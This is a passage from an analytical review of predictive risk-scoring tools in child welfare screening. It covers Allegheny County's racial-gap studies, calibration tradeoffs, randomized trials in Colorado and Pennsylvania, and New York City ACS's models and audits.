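change in gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

Anything that changed both rates equally cancels out. The remaining change in the gap is the tool's effect only if the two rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the gap before the launch, and they say that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in screening.

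Yet Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe several other changes introduced with the tool. The county stopped requiring a home visit before staff could close a referral involving a child aged four to six. It began requiring one for any family with at least four referrals in two years and no investigation. Screeners also took a larger part in decisions that supervisors had previously made. If these changes affected Black and white families differently, the 3.3 points include that effect too.

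The pattern across scores is better evidence that the tool itself mattered. Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, where the software usually sets investigation as the default, the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. The reduction at these scores lasted, while the overall gap dropped sharply at first and then partly rebounded. However, the new rule on home visits could also explain some of the reduction at high scores, because it applied to families with repeated referrals, who tend to score high.

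For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could use referrals that the county must investigate by law, whatever the score, as a comparison group. This does not work for screening decisions, because the county investigated all of these referrals before and after it introduced the tool. The comparison starts in 2015 because the county had deleted the older records. In their preferred version, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.8 percentage points among referrals that staff could screen out and by 0.1 points among those they could not. The difference, 1.7 points, is 48% of the earlier gap.

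Since investigators never see the score, any real effect must come from a change in which families they visit. The estimate is also imprecise. It is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no change. The extra comparison group would remove the effect of a countywide effort to reduce racial gaps in removals, but not the effect of new rules that applied only to referrals that staff could close.

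A smaller gap does not necessarily mean fewer investigations of Black families. At the highest scores, the tool mainly raised investigation rates, and the results suggest the increase was disproportionately among white families. The added investigations could still be good for children. Screened-out referrals followed by a child entering foster care within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of white referrals and from 3.0% to 2.7% of Black referrals. Unsubstantiated investigations became 18% less common in both groups. But among high-scoring families, there were more investigations with no removal in the following six months. Whether those families benefited depends on what help they received, which the study does not measure.

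Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who helped build the tool, disclose that they continue to work with the county and have interests in a company that does data analytics consulting. Their estimates have also changed. In 2022 the Associated Press quoted an unpublished analysis by the developers that found "no statistically significant effect" on the screening gap. A 2023 draft of the study, cited in Allegheny County's 2024 research summary, put the reduction among the highest-risk referrals at 83%, compared with 65% in the published article. The draft also reported a 73% reduction for removals, but it counted only families already under investigation.

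The before-and-after results for screening are closer than the headlines suggest:

| Study | Later period | Unit | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | August 2016 to May 2018 | Children | 7.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | December 2016 to May 2018 | Children | 9.4 points | 7.4 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Mid-2016 to September 2019 | Referrals | 10.9 points | 7.6 points |

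None of the three shows the gap widening after the tool arrived, and all show that most of it remained. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change. The evidence supports a modest narrowing, but its exact size and cause are uncertain. In Colorado, the randomized trial *Better Together?* (2025) tested a similar score, and the gap in investigations narrowed among low-scoring children instead.

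### Whether screeners became more alike

A shared score might make decisions more consistent if a family's chances of being investigated depend on who answers the phone. The 2019 and 2026 studies reach different conclusions about whether it did.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince looked at the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals both before and after the tool's launch. After adjusting for differences in caseloads, they found no significant change in how much the screeners differed from one another in how often they screened children in or how accurate those decisions were. The same was true when they analyzed Black and white children separately. They warn that a group this small probably could not have revealed a change.

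Rittenhouse and colleagues required only 20 referrals per screener in each period, which let them include 29 screeners, but they measured only the difference between each screener's investigation rates for Black and white referrals. These differences varied much less after the tool arrived, and several screeners with very large gaps moved toward the average. However, the figures are not adjusted for the cases each screener happened to receive, and 20 referrals are very few. If a screener investigates half of Black referrals and half of white referrals in the long run, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 22 percentage points in a sample of ten each. The 2026 result is a reasonable sign that the tool reduced the largest gaps, but it does not show that screeners became more consistent in general, which is what the 2019 evaluation tested.

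### How a calibrated score can burden groups unequally

A narrower racial gap in investigations is weak evidence of which children the tool scores wrongly. Even a calibrated model can wrongly flag more children in one group while missing more in the other. Suppose a model scores two groups of 1,000 children, and in both groups 40% of the children with a high score later enter foster care, as do 5% of those with a low score. If 400 children in group A score high, compared with 200 in group B, the model wrongly flags 240 children in group A and 120 in group B, but misses 30 in group A and 40 in group B.

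| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, later removed | 160 | 80 |
| High score, not removed | 240 | 120 |
| Low score, later removed | 30 | 40 |
| Low score, not removed | 570 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 240 ÷ 810 = 29.6% | 120 ÷ 880 = 13.6% |
| False negative rate | 30 ÷ 190 = 15.8% | 40 ÷ 120 = 33.3% |

A child in group A who would never enter foster care is more than twice as likely to get a high score as such a child in group B. The opposite error falls more heavily on group B, where the model misses a third of the children who are later removed. If h is the share of a group that scores high, then

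false positive rate = 0.60h ÷ (0.60h + 0.95(1 − h))

and this rises with h even though the score's meaning never changes. The county could equalize the rates by setting a higher threshold for group A. It would then have to close referrals from group A that it would investigate in group B at the same estimated risk.

Group A has the stronger complaint if a high score leads to a useless investigation, but group B does if it leads to help that parents want. The same conflict arises in Allegheny because its first model gave high scores to 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children.

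### If removals are themselves biased

The example takes removals at face value, but a model trained on biased removals will reproduce the bias.

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) offers the strongest evidence that such bias exists, drawing on more than 200,000 maltreatment allegations in Michigan. A gap in removal rates alone would not prove bias, because a larger share of Black children might be in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research that links poverty to maltreatment and finds that racial gaps shrink, and sometimes reverse, after accounting for income. To separate bias from differences in danger, Baron and colleagues needed to know what would have happened to removed children if they had stayed at home.

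Baron and colleagues' solution relies on the agency assigning cases to investigators almost at random. Investigators who rarely remove children leave at home the kind of children whom stricter colleagues would remove, and those children's later records show how often maltreatment recurs. The researchers treated a new investigation within six months as a sign of recurrence. They found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, a gap they call an unwarranted disparity. Hotline screeners accounted for at most 19% of it, and investigators for the rest.

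With a bias of that size, the agency in the example would remove group A's children 55% more often than group B's children in the same danger. A group A child with a 40% chance of removal would then be in the same danger as a group B child with about a 26% chance (0.40 ÷ 1.55). The same score would therefore indicate less danger in group A, even though it was perfectly calibrated to removals. Using the score could also add the investigators' bias to hotline decisions, which had been less unequal.

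However, in the 2023 working paper, Baron and colleagues find the bias concentrated among children who would be at risk of further maltreatment at home, and they suggest that white children may suffer from "under-placement". The bias may therefore not consist mainly of needless removals of Black children. A model trained on such records would score some endangered white children too low. The Allegheny tool seems to have brought more high-risk white families into investigation, which could correct part of the bias.

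*The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare* (Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, 2023) finds that Black children are overrepresented in foster care mainly because agencies investigate them more often, and that investigators then remove Black and white children at similar rates. This can still be consistent with the Michigan result. If screeners send Black children for investigation on weaker grounds, the Black children investigated will be in less danger on average, and equal removal rates will hide unequal treatment. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, by Baron, Doyle and colleagues, estimates that investigators record the race of 8–9% of children differently from how those children identify, which conceals about 24% of the unwarranted disparity in foster care placement.

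Rittenhouse and colleagues apply this approach to Allegheny. They estimate that, among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, Black children were about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to be screened in before the tool was introduced and 6 to 7 points more likely afterwards. But they measure that potential by whether a child left at home enters foster care within six months, so their test relies on removal decisions, which critics distrust. They acknowledge that removals can be mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool probably did not change how often this happens, so a change over time is still informative. They report similar results when they use later investigations instead. This is a fair defense of the claim that the gap narrowed, but it cannot establish how much unfairness remained, because a constant bias in removals would distort both estimates.

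The hospital records, which do not depend on caseworkers, suggest that the scores reflect more than prejudice. But in the developers' test of Version 2, high-risk status predicted injury less well for Black children than for others, as one would expect if biased removals had inflated some Black children's scores. Hospital data are also biased, since doctors are more likely to report suspected abuse when the child is Black, according to several studies cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues. A more direct test would compare injury rates for Black and white children with the same score. If Black children with a score of 18 had clearly fewer injuries than white children with the same score, that would be strong evidence that the model overstates the danger to Black children.

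## Randomized trials of risk scores in Colorado and Pennsylvania

A randomized trial can separate a score's effect from that of other changes, which before-and-after studies like those from Allegheny County cannot fully do. Chance alone determines which families' scores the staff can see, so the two groups start out alike, and a later difference too large to be luck must come from the score. Researchers have run such trials in two Colorado counties and in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. All three trials tested models by Vaithianathan and her colleagues, who also built Allegheny's tool, so the results may not hold for other developers' models.

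### A trial with 4,681 children

The most detailed results are in *Better Together?*, a paper by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, revised in February 2026. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, which they do not name. Three or four teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. They read the caller's allegation aloud, look up the family's history and discuss the case until they all agree. They choose to investigate about 30% of referrals.

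Like Allegheny's, the model predicts removal within two years, using the same method and the same scale from 1 to 20. Its AUC is 0.76. The chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Unlike Allegheny's current version, it does not use the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly all the records that the model uses, so the score summarized the family's history and added very little new information.

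The software randomized households, so siblings normally fell into the same group. The final sample has 4,681 children named on 2,832 referrals. A family stayed in its group for the whole trial, even if someone reported it again. Teams saw no score for families in the comparison group. For the other families, teams could choose whether to look at the score and whether to use it. Their notes record a score for 73% of the children who had one. Teams may have looked at more scores than that, because a note-taker could forget to record one.

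About a third of the children who entered the trial are missing from the analysis. Some had a sibling already in the trial or had received a score during a pilot, and others went to meetings that did not use the tool. Grimon and Mills also left out 238 children because an early fault overwrote their original group assignments, which the developers supplied. As a precaution, they dropped another 243 children with more than one report before the first team meeting, because the software had randomized some of them more than once. The remaining groups were well matched in age, family history and earlier hospital visits. The results do not cover the most urgent calls, because staff sent an investigator before the software could compute a score.

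### What happened to the children

Grimon and Mills followed the children through Colorado's hospital records, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. They combined six counts into one "harm index": urgent visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, intentional injuries, and diagnoses of maltreatment. As in the Allegheny hospital study, these outcomes come from doctors, not caseworkers.

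| Outcome | Change when teams could see a score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | p = 0.046 |
| Hospital or emergency visits for injury | 21% lower | p = 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | About 60% fewer | p = 0.004, but not a planned test |
| Investigations, removals and new referrals | No detectable change | |

A p-value of 0.068 means that if the score had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 7 times in 100. The corresponding 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 44% fewer injury visits to 2% more. The trial is fair evidence that the score prevented some injuries, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many.

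The standard deviation measures how widely children differ on the index. Children who entered foster care during the trial averaged 0.46 standard deviations more harm than the others, and the effect of 0.05 is about a ninth of that gap. If the score could help only when a team looked at it, the effect on children whose scores teams looked at was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.05 ÷ 0.73).

An earlier draft reported a 29% fall in injury visits. Grimon and Mills do not explain the difference in the current paper, but the two versions use different samples. The earlier figure comes from 3,431 children, among whom injury visits fell by 0.060 per child from an average of 0.210. The current figure covers all 4,681 children, including those reported late in the trial, who had little time to appear in the hospital records. Grimon and Mills still find a somewhat larger effect on the index when they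 count only children from the first year. They do not use this as their main result because they had not registered the restriction in advance, which is a good reason to prefer the lower figure.

Grimon and Mills first listed injuries and emergency visits as planned outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists publish plans for their trials. They described the hospital measures in more detail in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the records. The plan lists the measures separately and does not combine them into an index. The index's p-value of 0.046 is close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the result could depend on how researchers combine the measures, although Grimon and Mills report several alternatives.

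The finding about the worst 1% looks stronger but concerns only about 20 children. The paper's claim that the tool saved public money also depends on it. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, and Grimon and Mills estimate that preventing the maltreatment of 20 children would save at least $1.25 million. They acknowledge that many of those children may already have been abused or neglected, which would make the savings smaller.

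The evidence on race is much weaker. Only 170 of the children, or 3.6%, were recorded as Black, and race was unknown for 29%. Among children with below-median scores, Black children in the comparison group were 60 percentage points more likely than others to be screened in, and this gap nearly disappeared when teams had the score. Some of the groups compared contain as few as 23 Black children, so the size of the gap may be partly due to chance, and it would be unwise to expect the same reduction elsewhere.

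The score also seemed to shrink the gaps in hospital-recorded harm between Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children and other children by 50% to 80%. Grimon and Mills reported this result as highly significant in earlier drafts, but later found that they had misapplied a software command. In the corrected analysis, the reductions could be due to chance.

### How a score can help without being followed

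The teams' screen-in rate was about the same across the score scale, with or without the tool, so they were not simply investigating the families with the highest scores. Children could still benefit if the teams chose better among families with similar scores.

Suppose that 10 of 100 reported children will be injured if nobody steps in. The agency can investigate 30 of the 100, and investigations prevent half of the injuries that would otherwise occur among those 30. If the team picks 30 children who include 3 of the 10, it prevents 1.5 injuries on average and 8.5 still happen. If a better discussion leads the team to pick 30 who include 6 of the 10, it prevents 3 on average and 7 still happen. Injuries fall by 18% with the same number of investigations.

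Two findings suggest that something like this happened. When the teams had the score, children whose cases they closed went on to suffer less harm (by 0.06 standard deviations, p ≈ 0.07), and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score. Since investigators normally did not see the score, the most likely explanation is that the teams were sending them to different families.

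A high score is also a poor guide to who needs another visit, because it means that a child is likely to enter foster care, not that a new investigation would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been through an investigation in the previous year, and many had an open case. The law also limits what a team can do with a score. Colorado requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no record, and a team cannot investigate a family with a long record over a call that does not describe abuse or neglect.

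Grimon and Mills think that the score spared the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to the new allegation. The teams' notes fit this explanation, though not conclusively. With the score available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those in which the team had noted that something was unclear or had talked for at least 15 minutes. The number itself may have mattered less than the reminder to consider the family's past, but the trial could not separate the two effects. A comparison with teams given a written summary of the family's history but no score would help to settle this.

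Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had relied on the score alone and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children the teams had investigated, but whose scores fell below that cutoff, would have been no worse off without an investigation. Even under this assumption, which favors the score, children would have fared no better than when teams used the score as they saw fit. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

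A more limited rule, such as investigating every child who scores 20, might have helped before the teams had the tool. In the comparison group, later harm to children who had that score and whose cases the teams closed was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was about 0.1, so a mandatory rule could have prevented much less harm.

### What caseworkers say about the score

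Douglas County, a smaller site in Colorado, began a separate year-long trial in February 2019. It randomized meetings instead of families, so a family reported more than once could be reviewed by a team with the score one time and a team without it the next. If half the teams have the score, a family reported three times has a 7 in 8 chance of being reviewed by at least one of them (1 − ½³). Over time, the two groups become too similar to compare. This design and disruption from COVID-19 left the trial too small to detect effects on children. Teams with the score had slightly shorter discussions and were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases. They did not close fewer low-risk cases.

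The county also let researchers record some of the meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts covering 207 referrals. The teams had scores for only some of these referrals, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral. In meetings with the tool, they were supposed to form a first view of the case, look at the score and then make a final decision.

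When the score matched their view, the caseworkers said so and discussed it no further. They saw little use in scores near the middle of the scale. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, which could have helped them interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score itself, a number from 1 to 20. Workers in the larger Colorado trial did the same, so agencies may need to display the probability more prominently if they want staff to use it.

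When the caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually looked for a reason to discount it. They closed one case with a score of 19 because the family's problems were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. This was reasonable, since the model did not use any information about the new allegation. Some workers guessed that high scores came from the parents' criminal records, which the model did not use, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

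Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team changed its mind. In the other, the team had decided to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation of both. Across all the referrals, the researchers found no relationship between the score and the decision.

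It is hard to see how scores that change so few decisions could reduce injury visits by a fifth. The explanation may be when teams saw the score. In the larger trial, a team member normally looked it up after the group had heard the allegation but before it settled on a decision, so the score could influence the discussion. In Douglas County, the team had already formed a view before seeing the score, and people are generally reluctant to abandon a view they have just defended. The Douglas recordings also date from the tool's early days, and the workers knew that researchers were watching. Nobody has tested the effect of timing directly, although an agency could easily do so by showing the score at different points in different meetings.

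*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to screen in referrals with the same score and similar circumstances. But experience did not seem to help the senior workers compensate for wrong scores like those Allegheny's screeners saw.

### A county where only morning teams saw the score

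A large county in the western United States introduced a score in December 2021. Because of a software limitation, its case management system could display the score in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones, which created something close to an experiment. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) use this difference and data on about 130,000 child-referral pairs (one child on one referral) from October 2020 to September 2023.

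Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk referrals and to send more of those they screened in to the gentler assessment track instead of a formal investigation. The score did not make high-risk referrals more likely to lead to an investigation. The effects were small and faded, even though teams looked at the score more often as the months went on. They suggest that workers may have learned what they could from the score or stopped paying attention to it. The model may also have become less accurate.

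However, morning and afternoon teams may have differed for other reasons. After the county introduced the score, morning teams screened in 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was about the same. The county's earlier time records are too unreliable to show whether a similar gap existed before then. The paper presents a before-and-after comparison of the two sessions as its main method but later states that the data made this comparison impossible. Its findings are therefore much weaker evidence than those of a randomized trial.

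The results for children also conflict. In one of the paper's analyses, children were about 3 percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years when the team used the score. In another, 56% of children were reported again when the team used it and 51% when it did not. Neither comparison shows that using the score caused the difference, because teams chose when to consult it and may have done so more often in worrying cases.

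The county's screen also colored the scores from green to red, which let the researchers compare referrals just above and just below each change of color. Teams were more likely to investigate referrals just inside the red zone than those just below it, although the estimated risk was almost the same. But crossing from "very low" to "low" risk made an investigation less likely, which has no obvious explanation, and the other two boundaries had no clear effect. These results are not strong evidence that colors affect decisions, but agencies should still test their color schemes.

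Haim and Vaithianathan also argue that choosing cases by score alone would have outperformed the staff. They measure performance by how well each method identifies children who are later removed from home, which is the event the model was trained to predict. When Grimon and Mills measured a similar model's performance by hospital visits, relying on the score alone did no better than letting teams use it freely. A model can therefore appear to outperform its users when performance is measured by removals but not when it is measured by injuries.

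### More foster care in Northampton County

The Northampton trial is the only one of the three that found a clear increase in foster care. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a score alongside the usual records for some of the referrals. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. It also reduced later maltreatment referrals. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

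*New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, an article by LehighValleyNews.com, describes how the county used its model during an earlier trial run. The model predicted a child's chance of being placed outside the home within a year, which was about 1% for children labeled "very low" risk and 38% for those labeled "very high". Hotline screeners did not see the score. Supervisors ran the model on reports that screeners wanted to close, and if the score was between 1 and 8, they could close the case without reading the file. This saved time, but it also meant that the screener might be the only person to review a low-scoring case. The later trial may have used a different procedure.

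Because Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomized access to the score, they can attribute the additional placements to it, but this does not establish whether those placements were good for the children. Foster care can take a child out of serious danger, but it also separates the child from parents and often from siblings, friends and school. The score did what the county hoped if the additional children placed would otherwise have been badly hurt, but it did harm if they would have been safe at home with some support.

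Researchers cannot answer this question by measuring the model's accuracy, because the score can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose that, without the score, the county would place 38 of every 100 children labeled "very high" risk outside their homes. If supervisors see the label and place 5 more, the rate rises to 43 and the warnings look more accurate, even though no child was in greater danger. Allegheny tries to avoid this by hiding the score from investigators.

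The drop in later referrals is better news, and may mean that the placements and services made children safer. But children in foster care are also away from their parents, so neighbors and teachers have less to report about the home. Spending six months of a one-year follow-up in care could alone reduce a child's referrals, even if the placement was unnecessary. Leaving out the children in foster care would not solve the problem, because the score affected which children were placed. It is also hard to separate the effect of foster care from that of the services, because the score increased both.

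Families who receive services see more professionals who must report suspected abuse, which would tend to increase referrals. A fall in referrals would therefore be encouraging, particularly if it lasted after children returned home. To find out whether the additional placements helped, researchers would need to follow both groups for years and compare injuries, schooling and time in care.

Intervention can decrease when agencies use scores after the hotline stage. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) examined 121 counties in eight states and found that agencies confirmed maltreatment about 1% less often after they began using predictive models during investigations. The decrease was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. His study was not randomized, so other changes may have occurred around the time agencies adopted the models.

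### Harm to the families who are investigated

None of these studies measured the harm that an investigation or placement did to the family. This matters even in the large Colorado trial, where the number of investigations did not change, because the score seems to have changed which families were investigated. A family often never learns of a report that is closed at the hotline, but if the case goes forward, a stranger questions the children and inspects the home, and the parents may fear losing their children. Hospital records would show almost none of this distress. They also miss most neglect and emotional abuse, so they understate the harm from maltreatment too.

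A frightening investigation could reduce the injuries recorded by hospitals without making any child safer, because parents who have been through one may hesitate to take an injured child to a doctor who must report suspected abuse. There is no direct evidence that this happened in Colorado, and the stable investigation rate makes it unlikely to explain the whole result. It would be a bigger problem in a trial where the score increased the number of investigations.

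Interviews with parents and children in both groups would help, as would school attendance records. Grimon and Mills had planned to compare truancy and test scores, which might have revealed disruption as well as benefits, but they could not get the school records.

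## New York City's scoring of families with open cases

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) scores families later in the process than Allegheny County does. A state hotline takes the calls, and ACS says state law requires it to look into a child's home after any report of abuse or neglect, even one that may be fake (Max, 2026, *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports*). ACS uses the scores to help decide which families already under investigation get a second review. The Imprint reported that Virginia Eubanks, an author who condemns such models in general, compared New York favorably with Allegheny because New York's hotline screeners do not use one.

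ACS adopted the models after a change of leadership. *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* (Abdurahman, 2021) recounts that in 2016 ACS commissioner Gladys Carrión said of predictive analytics, "It scares the hell out of me." She worried that it could infringe civil liberties and draw more Black and Latino families into the system. She resigned later that year, after the killing of Zymere Perkins, a boy whose family ACS had investigated several times. Her successor went ahead with the models, which ACS staff built with help from researchers at two local universities.

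### How the model picks 3,000 cases

ACS first used its severe-harm model in May 2018. On the tenth day of an investigation, the software estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. Each case gets the score of its highest-scoring child, much like the household rule that auditors criticized in Allegheny. ACS conducts about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them (6%), so it reviews those with the highest scores. These figures come from the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), which city law requires every year.

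Much of what the public knows about the model comes from The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*. Its reporters obtained the agency's internal technical audit, which describes a model with 279 variables. They write that ACS based the model on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The training data must also have included children who were not harmed, so that the model could learn to distinguish the two groups.

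The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) gives a different training period, April 2014 to April 2016. ACS has since retrained the model on about 815,000 observations from 2012 to 2022. The list of 279 variables therefore describes an earlier version, and the 2026 disclosure does not give the current number.

During the same update, ACS began scoring families in CARES, the city's form of alternative response. More cases now go to CARES, and ACS says it needs to identify the children at risk there too. Some families that ACS assigned to CARES instead of an investigation can now receive the extra review.

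### What goes into a score

Between them, The Markup and an August 2026 article in Defector name a few dozen of the variables at most. They fall into several groups:

| Kind of factor | Examples |
|---|---|
| What happened to the child | Injuries that caseworkers found earlier; a positive drug or alcohol test |
| Earlier contact with ACS | Number of calls about the child and their length in minutes; past cases, including those with no finding of maltreatment |
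| Poverty and housing | State of the home; "financial resource management"; being "unable/unwilling" to meet basic needs |
| Place | Borough, zoning area and community district |
| Family and health | Mother's age; number and ages of siblings; caretaker's physical and mental health |
| Parent's own childhood | Whether the parent suffered abuse as a child |

Only the first group of factors is mainly about what someone did to a child or failed to prevent. The phrase "unable/unwilling" puts a parent who cannot afford food in the same category as one who withholds it. A mother cannot change her age or the fact that she was abused as a girl, but these facts may still help predict harm. A child's age is also no one's fault, yet it is useful to know because a baby is easier to injure than a ten-year-old. Neighborhood is harder to defend as a factor, because it may partly measure where ACS looks.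 Jenna Lauter of the New York Civil Liberties Union told The Markup that the data is skewed because ACS has offices in some neighborhoods and not in others.

The model counts calls, including false reports, so a malicious caller could push a family up the list. Katie Valdez, whose lawsuit Max describes, says caseworkers visited her home repeatedly for more than a year, sometimes at night, and searched her children's bodies for signs of abuse. Her former partner pleaded guilty in 2025 to filing false reports. Nobody has said whether the model ever flagged her family.

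Neither article gives the variables' weights, so some of the most troubling variables may barely affect the score. When auditors removed the most contested data from Allegheny's model, it lost almost no accuracy. ACS could run the same test by refitting its own model without data on neighborhood or the parent's childhood.

### How often the score is right

The city's disclosures give no AUC, precision or error rates for any ACS tool. But the internal audit states that the model's predictions about the cases it selects "are more likely to be incorrect than correct" because severe harm is rare, which means that most of the flagged families are false positives.

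This could still be a reasonable way to choose cases, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 5% of the 50,000 investigations, or 2,500, are followed by substantiated abuse. If the unit picked 3,000 cases at random, it would find about 150 of those 2,500. A model five times as good would find 750, for a precision of 25%. The unit would also review 2,250 families in which the predicted event never happens, and it would miss 1,750 of the 2,500 cases.

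According to The Markup, the audit found that the model predicted past harm better than the criteria ACS had used before, such as whether the child was under one or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. In its account of the state comptroller's 2023 audit, VICE reported that ACS told the comptroller the model also outperformed experienced caseworkers, with fewer false positives and more equal results by race. But the agency could not produce logs of its bias tests or tell the comptroller how often it ran them. City & State (2023) reported that the comptroller's office also found evidence in the same audit that ACS takes steps against bias.

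The retrained model's test may also have been easier than the old one's. ACS tested the earlier version on investigations that closed after those in the training data, which resembles real use. The retrained model's training and test cases both come from 2012 to 2022. For two of its other models, ACS states that no family appears in both sets, but it doesn't state this in its entry for the severe-harm model. Overlap of this kind inflated Allegheny's first reported AUC.

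### What the agency's audit found about race

The model does not use race as a variable, but the audit acknowledges that the model uses "variables that may act as partial proxies for race (e.g., geography)". The audit also "found substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", according to Defector. ACS attributes the variation partly to genuine differences among the groups and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases" in the data.

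Neither Defector nor The Markup reports how large the variation was, or whether it was in the scores, the outcomes or the errors. The agency's explanation is plausible, but ACS cannot confirm it from its own records, because real differences in danger and biased investigations would both leave more substantiated allegations in one group's files. An outside measure, such as the hospital records researchers used in Pittsburgh, would help distinguish the two.

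There is good reason to suspect that the records are biased. People in New York City report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, according to The Markup. In a racial equity audit that ACS commissioned in 2020, participants described the agency as "a predatory system" that targets Black and Latino parents, according to The Bronx Defenders (2025), a group that represents parents in court. These are perceptions and don't measure bias, but they include the views of ACS's own employees.

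Marisa Kaufman, a spokesperson for ACS, told The Markup that the agency checks whether the model performs similarly for all groups and makes similar predictions for children with similar histories. The second check can miss the main problem, which is uneven reporting. The model may make similar predictions for two children with four past reports each, even though neighbors and teachers reported one family for things they would have overlooked in the other.

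### Scores that allot help and scores that add scrutiny

Defector counts six algorithms at ACS, up from four in the city's previous annual disclosure. One forecasts workloads and the other five score families. Several concern "prevention services", meaning counseling, parenting programs and similar help for families whose children remain at home.

| Tool | First used | What it predicts | What ACS does with it |
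|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | May 2018 | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | Picks cases for extra review |
| Prevention score card | September 2021 | Substantiated maltreatment within 24 months of starting services | Groups service providers by the risk of their families, to compare them fairly |
| Housing prioritization | April 2023 | An application for homeless shelter within 12 months | Helps to find families for 100 housing vouchers |
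| Caseload projection | July 2024 | Open investigations in each borough | Plans staffing |
| Service utilization | January 2025 | Substantiated maltreatment within 24 months of services ending | Finds low-risk families who stay in services for a long time |
| Family team conference | February 2025 | Substantiated maltreatment within 24 months of about day 100 of services | Picks planning meetings for an ACS specialist to attend |

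Three of these predict repeat maltreatment. Washington (2025), in *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, reports that ACS began using the repeat maltreatment model in 2017 to monitor families in prevention services. The model had more than 260 data points. At least 70 came from a caseworker's assessment of the family, including coping and mental health, and at least 21 recorded enrollments in therapy programs. A parent who accepts therapy therefore adds to the data the model uses, although Washington does not report whether this raises or lowers the score. Parents do not always accept services voluntarily. One mother told Washington that ACS had given her a choice of services, services under court supervision, or removal of her child.

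The housing model has much milder consequences than the severe-harm model. If it wrongly ranks a family high, a service provider meets the family to discuss its housing needs and may offer a voucher to people who would have managed without one. That leaves one fewer for other families, because there are only 100 vouchers. If the severe-harm model wrongly ranks a family high, that family itself faces more questions from an agency that can seek to take its children. Using signs of poverty is also easier to justify in the housing model, because a high ranking may lead to an apartment.

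The housing score uses only ACS's records, so it does not reflect an eviction notice that no caseworker wrote down. It also predicts who will apply for shelter, so it may not identify families who are just as badly housed but crowd in with relatives to avoid the shelters. Defector objects that the ranking disguises a political choice to fund so few vouchers. Making the model more accurate would not resolve that objection, but the city has to distribute the 100 vouchers somehow, and the provider's visit gives families a chance to correct a wrong prediction.

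The family conference model falls between the two. ACS presents the specialist's attendance as a way to tailor services, but the model selects families by their chance of a future finding of maltreatment. A parent might reasonably see the specialist as a source of help or as another investigator. The service utilization model could reduce scrutiny by drawing attention to low-risk families who no longer need services, though ACS describes it as a tool for studying capacity.

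### Who is told about the scores

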